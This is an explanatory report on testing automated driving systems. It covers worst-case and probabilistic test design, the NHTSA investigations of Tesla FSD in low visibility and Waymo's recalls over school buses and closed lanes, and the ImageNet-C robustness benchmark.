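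Test A is at least as hard as test B if every way of driving that is safe in A is also safe in B. Starting the other vehicle closer, making it faster, or placing the stationary vehicle ahead nearer removes some safe options and adds none. So the hardest version of each test has the other vehicle moving at the speed limit and the vehicle ahead stationary. For a given starting position and speed of the tested car, only the distances to those two vehicles are left to vary.

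Suppose the car is 20 metres from the junction and moving at 5 metres per second (m/s). It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and the cross traffic moves at 15 m/s. Waiting is safe, because the car can stop in about 3 metres (5² / (2 × 4)). Going first is safe on two conditions.

1. The car must reach the junction before the other vehicle. In t seconds it covers 5t + ½ × 2 × t² metres, which comes to 20 after about 2.6 seconds. The other vehicle covers about 39 metres in that time, so it must start at least that far away.
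2. The car must then be able to stop behind the stationary vehicle. It reaches the junction at 5 + 2 × 2.6 = 10.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 10.2² / (2 × 4) metres, so the road beyond must be clear for about 13 metres.

The hardest test that the car can pass by going first therefore has a gap of 39 metres and 13 metres of clear road. The test becomes too easy if the other vehicle starts more than 60 metres away, because a car that ignores it completely still gets across first. At a steady 5 m/s the car reaches the junction in 4 seconds, and the other vehicle covers 60 metres in that time.

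| Distance of the other vehicle | Safe options, with 13 metres clear beyond | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Under 39 m | Wait | The car does not pull out too soon |
| 39 to 60 m | Wait, or speed up and go first | The car adapts to the other vehicle |
| Over 60 m | Wait, or go first, even at the same speed | Nothing about how it handles conflict |

The calculation treats vehicles as points, so a real test needs somewhat more room. No one knows exactly how an autopilot will accelerate and brake, either. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the critical distances and tried many combinations around them.

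### Impossible tests and empty ones

If the same car is 2 metres from the junction and the other vehicle is 5 metres away, the car crashes whatever the software does, because it needs 3 metres to stop and can't cross before the other vehicle arrives. Counting this crash against the software would be a false rejection.

Many automatic test generators do not check for such cases. Li and colleagues collected earlier analyses of who was to blame for the resulting crashes. The other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 crashes with AV-Fuzzer, which steers them in response to the car under test, and for all 1,109 with a method that placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed. Even on the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark, 25 of 104 crashes were not the fault of the car under test.

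These figures probably overstate the number of false rejections, because a careful driver avoids many crashes that would have been someone else's fault. Li and colleagues test only nominal conditions, in which other road users obey the rules, so they don't hold an autopilot responsible when another vehicle runs a stop sign. A carmaker can't exclude such cases, since people do run stop signs, but it can calculate whether its car had room to brake.

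Raw crash counts can also mislead because they may include duplicates. A tool called DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct. The other 48 repeated these four with changes to objects that didn't affect what the car should do.

False acceptance is easier to overlook, because nothing goes wrong during the test. Suppose two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, driving software that ignores the other vehicle will still pass the test. Random traffic produces many such encounters, so a long drive without incident may include very few in which the software had to react to avoid a collision.

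A car that never moves would pass a test that counts only collisions, so Li and colleagues recorded whether the car made progress when it safely could.

### What the eight autopilots did

In the table below, an unlabeled percentage is the share of tests in which the car failed at the switch from waiting to going. "Stuck" marks the number of starting states (combinations of position and speed) from which the car never went, however much room it had.

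| Autopilot | Merge, yield sign | Lane change | Intersection, yield signs | Intersection, traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8%; overcautious 12.7% | 29.4%; irrational 3.9% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | Stuck, 4 of 4 | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%; stuck, 2 of 4 | 47.5% | Stuck, 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Unsafe, 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | 5.1%; irrational 1.7% | 12.5%; irrational 3.8% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
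| MILE | 9.5% | Stuck, 2 of 2 | 60.3% | 16.0%; irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser | 6.8%; irrational 4.2% | Stuck, 2 of 2 | 71.5% | Stuck, 2 of 2 |
| LMDrive | 2.5%; irrational 4.9% | Stuck, 2 of 2 | Failed, 2 of 2 | Failed, 2 of 2 |

At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight failed at the switch in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. Typically the car pulled out even though it could not reach the junction in time. In the worked example, such a car would wait when the other vehicle is 10 metres away, pull out and crash when it is 30 metres away, and cross safely at 45 metres. LMDrive, the eighth, failed from both of its starting states at both kinds of intersection, sometimes by leaving its set route. The study's text and table give different figures for how many of these failures were dangerous.

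Li and colleagues chose distances close to the limit, so the percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. A wider range with more easy cases would have lowered every figure. The results still show a serious weakness, because all of these tests had a safe option, and in most of the failures at the switch that option was to wait.

Irrational failures, in which the car got through a tight gap but failed with a wider one, are rarer, at most 7.3% of tests in any situation. They are a more serious problem for stress testing because they can occur anywhere in the region that a pass on the hardest test was supposed to cover. The car that waits at 10 metres and crashes at 30 has also passed a harder test and failed an easier one, but that failure occurs near a limit that a tester can calculate, so the tester knows where to look.

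Of the eight autopilots, all four end-to-end systems had irrational failures, but Apollo was the only modular system that did. Some autopilots were also inconsistent when the difficulty did not change. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second vehicle did not affect whether it could merge. In earlier tests, some autopilots passed a scene but failed it when it was rotated on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged.

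All eight are open research systems. The results do not show how commercial robotaxis would do, because Li and colleagues did not test any.

### Starting from the middle of a manoeuvre

Testers also run fewer tests by assuming that a successful manoeuvre covers every moment within it. If a car brakes safely from 30 m/s, it passes through 27.5 m/s on the way down, so a separate test from 27.5 m/s seems unnecessary. Li and colleagues call an autopilot determinate if this holds, meaning that once the autopilot has adopted a way of driving, it would continue in the same way if the test started partway through. A determinate autopilot can still have more than one possible response to a situation.

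If a car always brakes at the same rate, its speed determines its stopping distance. Braking at 4 m/s², it takes 112.5 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It slows to 27.5 m/s in the first 18 metres and stops in the remaining 94.5 or so, the same distance it would need if it started at 27.5 m/s.

Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL behaved this way. Apollo needed 26 metres more to brake when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22 metres. A tester who had checked only the higher speed would have approved a braking distance that was far too short.

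None of the eight was determinate when accelerating. In one test, the Carla autopilot started 11 metres from an intersection at 5 m/s and crossed ahead of a vehicle 27.6 metres away. After travelling 2.7 metres, it was moving at 6.3 m/s and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly that state, the car accelerated more gently and the two collided.

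These properties determine how many tests are needed. If the autopilot is rational, a few tests around the hardest case that can be passed cover all the easier ones from the same starting state. If it is also determinate, the tester only needs to find the greatest distance at which each manoeuvre begins. If its braking and acceleration also change smoothly and in only one direction as speed increases, tests at a few speeds cover those in between. Li and colleagues write that without these properties, checking even a simple requirement, such as stopping before an obstacle, may take an infinite number of tests.

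### How much of stress testing survives

Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible at present. Their standard is very high, about one failure in 100 million hours of operation, as for other critical systems. They also conclude that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate. They suggest making braking and acceleration determinate by building them from a fixed rule that gives the car's next state from its present one. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system.

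In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) extends the argument to AI agents in general. He describes the usual assumption as "if it can handle the worst, it can handle the best" and says that experiments contradict it. He also objects to manufacturers citing the distance their software has driven in simulation, because the total does not show which situations the software encountered.

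The evidence supports a narrower conclusion about the value of worst-case testing than the one Sifakis draws. Stress tests are still a good way to find faults in these systems, because failing a hard test that the car could have passed reveals a fault whether or not the autopilot is rational. They are a poor way to certify the systems, because a tester can no longer skip the easier tests after the car passes a hard one. The study covers only short encounters with one main conflict, and nobody knows how often irrational failures would occur in dense traffic or with better software.

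### Sampling in proportion to real traffic

A tester can avoid the assumption by drawing situations at random, in proportion to how often they occur. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this is the only valid way to measure the quality of a learned system. Such a system will always make some mistakes, and developers can't fix them by finding a faulty line of code. A single failure is therefore weak evidence about the system's quality, which depends on its failure rate over a representative sample.

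His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%. A colleague with the opposite mix measures 86%. In Germany, where he puts the ratio of dogs to cats at three to four, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither sample had the same proportions of cats and dogs as the place where people would use the system.

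For a vehicle, the equivalent of the ratio of dogs to cats is a statistical model of the operational design domain. Wiesbrock's version starts with a structured list of everything that can occur in the domain, divided into classes such as strong, moderate or weak wind. The modeller gives each class a probability and describes how the classes depend on one another (for instance, fewer pedestrians are out in the rain). An algorithm then computes the probability of every combination, and the tester uses these probabilities to draw test cases.

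The model also gives a rule for when to stop. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate that the developers expect. The number of tests needed is at least

(z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of wrongly failing a good system and wrongly passing a bad one. Both are 1.645 if each risk is 5%. If the limit is 1% and the expected rate is half of that, the tester needs about 3,100 tests. For a limit of one in a million, again with half that rate expected, the number is about 32 million. For driving on public roads, Li and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety.

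This approach does not require the autopilot to be rational, because it does not use the result of one test to predict the result of a harder or easier one. It does require knowing how often different situations occur, and a small error in the probability of a rare hazard can matter a great deal. Sifakis adds that a sample drawn in proportion to ordinary traffic may contain too few of the rare situations that cause the worst harm.

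An average can also hide a failure that affects one group. In Wiesbrock's invented example, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses dark-skinned people at twice that rate but almost never misses light-skinned people, so the average just meets the limit. He therefore calculates a separate distribution for each group and requires a separate pass for each. His main worked model is about trains, which are easier to describe than cars because they stay on a track.

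### Letting a program write the edge cases

Most research goes in the other direction and looks for harder scenes. One method is adaptive stress testing, which engineers used on aircraft. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a search that uses two language models running on a laptop. The first model writes a scene as a list of objects and coordinates, and the second criticises it. After a revision, a simulator runs the scene 50 times. If the system under test fails often enough, the first model writes variations on the scene. Otherwise it must write a scene unlike the recent ones.

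One study used language models to generate 512 scenes for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. It compared these with 512 random scenes from each of two simpler generators. The robot completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the language models' scenes. In the worst scene, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it collided 89 times in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of those runs.

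Part of that difference arises because the language models usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas the random generators varied the numbers, so many random scenes were less crowded. A fair comparison would give both the same number of objects. The models also sometimes exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, so a robot could be wrongly rejected for failing in a room its specification doesn't cover. Hodge and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to random scenes because it covers far fewer of the possible layouts.

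Generated scenes also need a test oracle, a way to judge whether the car behaved correctly. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of InterFuser using a tool called CoCoMagic. The tool evolves a set of traffic scenes alongside a set of changes to them, such as adding a pedestrian or altering the weather. Each change comes with a metamorphic rule for how the car should respond, which serves as the oracle. CoCoMagic looks for combinations of scene and change where one version breaks the rule much more badly than the other.

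The method found more distinct severe differences than simpler searches did. It starts from recorded driving and penalises scenes that stray far from those recordings, so its results should also be more realistic. This kind of test suits irrational autopilots because it directly checks whether similar situations produce consistent behaviour.

### What one carmaker's engineers thought of the research

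*From Research to Practice* presented this kind of work to 21 practitioners at a single car company. The company's engineers first proposed 12 questions and rated them for importance and urgency. Two questions tied for the highest score, 4.4 out of 5: how the shift to end-to-end systems changes testing, and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The credibility of simulation came next, at 4.2.

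The reviewers then searched for research on the two leading questions and selected 17 papers. Sixteen are about generating critical scenarios, which helps find more failures. Only one is about completeness, or when to stop looking, which is what the company most needs to know before it releases a car.

The practitioners thought highly of a method that uses a car's braking and acceleration to compute the hardest scenes it can still manage, much as in the worked example above. They said differences between systems are clearest near the safety limit. They were more sceptical of two methods that use reinforcement learning to make a car violate requirements, because the resulting scenes might be unrealistic. They also doubted that pixel-level changes to camera images correspond to anything a real camera records.

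They were more interested in a pattern on a pedestrian's shirt that an algorithm had optimised to cause unsafe driving. This adversarial test pointed to a fault that also occurs without an adversary, since the company had seen its own perception software miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

Practical obstacles limit what the company can adopt. Many of its scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its engineers cannot yet freely alter, and several of the published methods chain together more tools than its systems can easily handle. These are first reactions from practitioners at one firm, who saw short presentations of the methods but did not try them as part of the review.

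### Simulators that learn to produce rare scenes

Recorded drives contain few near misses and little freak weather. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, gives this scarcity as a main reason for using world models in driving research. World models are neural networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. In a closed-loop test, the driving software responds to images generated by the world model, which then generates what the sensors would record next.

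Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The simulator produces camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses). Waymo's examples of rare events include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from November, describes a model whose output Xiaomi feeds to its own driving software. The model can generate 45 seconds of video from seven camera angles while keeping lane markings and traffic signs intact. *CrashDojo* (2026), also from November, proposes testing driving software with world models based on accidents.

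A valid test needs more than realistic images. Xiaomi's benchmark scores measure how closely generated images and video resemble real footage, not whether the other vehicles brake and swerve as real ones would or whether a crash in the simulator would also happen on a road.

The tester also has to work out whether the car could have passed. At the braking rate in the worked example, a car moving at 15 m/s needs 28 metres to stop. An elephant that appears 30 metres ahead is therefore a hard but fair test, but if it appears 25 metres ahead and there is no room to steer around it, no software could pass. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs reliable distances and speeds from the simulator as well as realistic video.

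## Automated cars on public roads: glare, closed lanes and school buses

Automated cars on public roads encounter conditions that their makers did not test or tested unrealistically. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates the resulting failures and can order a recall, which for driving software usually means an update. Manufacturers must describe each defect in writing, and these filings are the best public evidence of which tests might have found the defect.

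The filings on Tesla and Waymo are especially informative. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis.

### Warning the driver when the cameras fail

FSD uses only cameras to sense the road. Low sun, fog or dust can obscure their view, so Tesla added a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it does so in time.

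NHTSA began its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 with four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which could lead to a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that the person killed was a pedestrian. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that NHTSA is also checking whether six more crashes are related.

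Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes two seconds to react to a warning. The car covers 50 metres before the driver reacts and another 78 while braking at 4 m/s², so the driver needs the warning 128 metres away, or about five seconds before the impact. If fog has cut the cameras' view to 60 metres, an alert triggered by the sight of the obstacle comes too late for the driver to stop. The software has to react to the fog itself, and the car has to slow to about 15 metres per second so that the driver can stop within the visible distance.

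The detector can also raise false alarms. Suppose fog is present for one minute in every thousand, and the detector catches 99% of foggy minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers will soon ignore such a system, so its developers have good reason to make it less sensitive, but it will then miss more fog.

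NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks for counts of both kinds of error and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The alert's design matters because even a perfect detector is little help if the driver does not notice the alert.

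These conditions were foreseeable, since NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common". It does not include ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. It is less clear whether these conditions lay inside FSD's operational design domain, because NHTSA asks Tesla in the letter to state in which conditions FSD stays engaged and in which it hands over control. In public, Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have claimed that FSD works in almost all conditions. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions".

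A tester could run a repeatable test by placing a dummy vehicle on a closed track, thickening artificial fog in measured steps, and recording the distance at which FSD detects the dummy and when it warns the driver. The boundary is the fog density at which the detection distance falls below the stopping distance. NHTSA has asked for much the same measurements, including the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

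Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

### Cameras alone, or a second sensor

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese summary of the dispute, Tesla reasoned that sensors sometimes disagree and that the resulting ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla also fitted its own high-resolution radar to some cars, but gave it up on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal.

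Radar is useful alongside cameras because it fails for different reasons. Radio waves pass through fog and dust, glare from a low sun does not affect radar, and radar measures distance and relative speed directly. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well in the dark, though thick fog scatters its pulses. Many Chinese carmakers fit lidar as a backup, and its price has fallen enough for cheap models to include it.

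According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report from the American site Electrek, Tesla's engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He reportedly conceded later, in private messages, that high-resolution radar with cameras would work better than cameras alone, but said no available radar was good enough. These claims are second-hand, and better evidence may come from an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company gave NHTSA earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it "particularly relevant" to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system and has demanded the related emails and test records.

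Disagreement between sensors, which Tesla wants to avoid, is useful in the conditions under investigation, where cameras fail. If a radar detects something solid 80 metres ahead while the camera image is plain white, the mismatch is a sign that the camera is degraded. Tesla may still be right that one well-trained kind of sensor does better in ordinary driving. It also doesn't follow that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. To find out, Tesla would have to drive the same car through the same fog with and without radar, and NHTSA has asked for any such comparisons from around the time of the change.

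Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the glare problem. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. In November, according to 试驾备忘录, Tesla released a new version of FSD that adjusts speed in bad weather. The investigation was still open in early December.

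### School buses: a fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and more sensors would not have prevented most of the failures that led to its five recent recalls. All five concerned software or the conditions in which Waymo let the cars drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Update, already installed |
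| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | Interim limits on where and when they drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None yet; no freeway driving meanwhile |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Update, already installed |

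When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other drivers must generally wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a media report and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

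The rule that Waymo's cars must wait for a stopped school bus conflicted with another rule, that they must not obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, the second rule had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations from the police or other authorities and no collisions.

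School buses are easy to foresee, and nothing in the recall report suggests that they were outside the cars' operational design domain. The law also provides a precise pass criterion, or test oracle, because the car must stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds away. Software engineers routinely repeat old tests after every change, a practice called regression testing. Running the August release through simulated bus stops with different road layouts and waiting times would probably have exposed the fault. A single scene might not have, because the cars moved off only in certain circumstances.

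Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin still passed a bus that was loading children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop and then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

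A test of the driving software alone might have counted the car's behavior before the wrong answer as a success, because the car had stopped and asked for help. The system that failed also included a person looking at a screen hundreds of miles away, so a valid test has to include that person, the video feed and the wording of the question.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo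 pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the Austin case shows that some later incidents may have had a different cause.

### Floods and dead traffic lights

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it.

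This is the reverse of the fault that NHTSA suspects in Tesla's system. The sensors detected the flood water, but the software responded wrongly. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it recognised flood water. It also needed a test of how it responded at several depths and speeds, and a shallow artificial flood on a closed track is not difficult to arrange.

Waymo first shrank the operational design domain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, while it worked on a permanent solution. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on predicting where the water will be, and a car that meets an unexpected flood still needs to stop.

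During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars held up traffic by stopping at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow. A stress test that overloaded the remote staff with requests could have revealed this problem, which would not have appeared in a test with one car and one dead traffic light.

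### Closed lanes, twice in one year

Road works are also ordinary, but their layouts vary widely. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given more weight to avoiding another hazard.

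The seven Bay Area failures are not independent evidence, because cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake wherever the same scene recurs. One bad layout can confuse a whole fleet in a night. Human drivers differ, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. The count is therefore weak evidence of how many different layouts would confuse the software.

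Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes. Waymo released another update on 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic.

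From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. The restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, KQED reports in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

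Freeways were inside the operational design domain, because Waymo had approved them for driverless service. A repeatable test was also possible, at least after April. But replaying a recorded failure shows only that the new software handles that recording. A useful test would widen the gaps between the cones until a car could fit through, remove a sign, add a lorry that hides the first few cones, and repeat the scene at night. Waymo has used closed courses and phased road trials when expanding its service, and it can build such scenes in its simulator. The filings don't list the variations it tried between June and October, so outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the relevant ones or its simulated cones were too unlike real ones.

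The recall over police hand signals followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had been obeying the officer until something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), another Reuters report. A test that checks only whether the car understands the signals will miss this fault, because the car must also keep obeying a "stop" after the officer disappears from view. Testers could test for this by hiding the officer for one second, then two, then five.

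### What crash rates can and cannot show

Recalls list failures without showing how much safe driving surrounded them, so they don't establish that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on average than human drivers. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure cited alongside the recalls in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians in December 2025.

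The average crash rate is equally poor evidence about school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind its December recall or from the closed-lane incidents in the November one, so none of those events raised its crash rate. Even a collision might barely change that rate. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have five. One more crash, at a school bus, would change the reduction from 95% to 94%, although all the added risk would fall on children. Wiesbrock's remedy of setting a separate limit for each group whose risk an average hides would apply here too.

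A crash rate also combines miles driven by different versions of the software. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release that introduced the school-bus fault, so those miles could not have revealed it. A long safe record is good evidence about a new release only if the developers have used regression tests to show that the changes broke nothing.

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, so a fair comparison with human drivers has to use the same kinds of road and weather. If Waymo keeps its cars out of storms, its crash rate may fall without any improvement in how they handle water. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable benchmarks, but outsiders have reason to want to check such claims. In ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas*, Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, similarly asked whether Waymo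 would let a third party verify its school-bus fix.

American drivers have roughly one fatal accident for every 80 million miles. By the same rule that applied to simulated near collisions, an automated fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Serious injuries are more common, so comparing their rates takes less driving.

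The rate of a specific fault is more useful when measured against the number of times the cars met the condition. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles during the seven weeks in which they received the 12 school-bus citations. That is only one citation per 1.2 million miles, but if a car met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), the cars would have had 1,400 encounters and about one citation for every 120 of them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo how often each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus.

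Tesla's nine crashes can't be converted into a crash rate either, because nobody outside the company knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare. Nine may also be an undercount, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented the company from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that redactions in federal crash records further limit what the public can learn. Tesla has advertised that its worldwide fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". Sifakis's objection to boasts about simulated mileage also applies to real mileage. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, but to calculate a crash rate for fog it would also need to know how many of those miles were driven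 in fog.

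## Image classifiers: accuracy as pictures are degraded

A tester can measure how fog affects an image classifier's accuracy by adding fog to labelled photographs in controlled amounts and counting the errors. This is easier than testing on real roads, where the tester can't control the fog's density. The original labels can still be used to check the classifier's answers as long as the object is recognisable through the fog.

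### Fifteen kinds of damage at five strengths

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). They made it from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, using programs that damage a picture in 15 ways, which fall into four groups.

- Noise: the grain of a camera in low light, the randomness of light itself, and coloured specks from faulty data.
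- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and fast movement towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, local stretching, coarse pixels and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types of damage has five severities, so a classifier is tested on 75 damaged versions of the same photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to know how a classifier performs on types of damage it was not trained on, so they discourage researchers from using these types in training.

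To score a classifier on one type of damage, the tester adds up its error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The result is called the corruption error. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps hard types of damage, such as fog, from counting for more than easy ones, such as brightness. The mean corruption error is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 types.

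| | Clean pictures | Severities 1 to 5 | Sum of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fog | 44 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 350 |
| New classifier, fog | 24 | 30, 40, 50, 70, 90 | 280 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 44 | 45, 47, 50, 53, 55 | 250 |
| New classifier, brightness | 24 | 25, 27, 30, 33, 35 | 150 |

The new classifier's corruption error is 280/350, or 80%, for fog and 150/250, or 60%, for brightness. If these were the only two types of corruption, its mean corruption error would be 70%.

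The new classifier was already much better on clean pictures, so that result does not show that it is more robust. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each classifier's clean error at each of the five severities. For fog this gives (280 − 5 × 24) / (350 − 5 × 44), which is 160/130, or 123%. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy more.

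Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a later network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean pictures, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error of 76.7%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between the two on the relative measure, because ResNet-50 still lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet when pictures were degraded.

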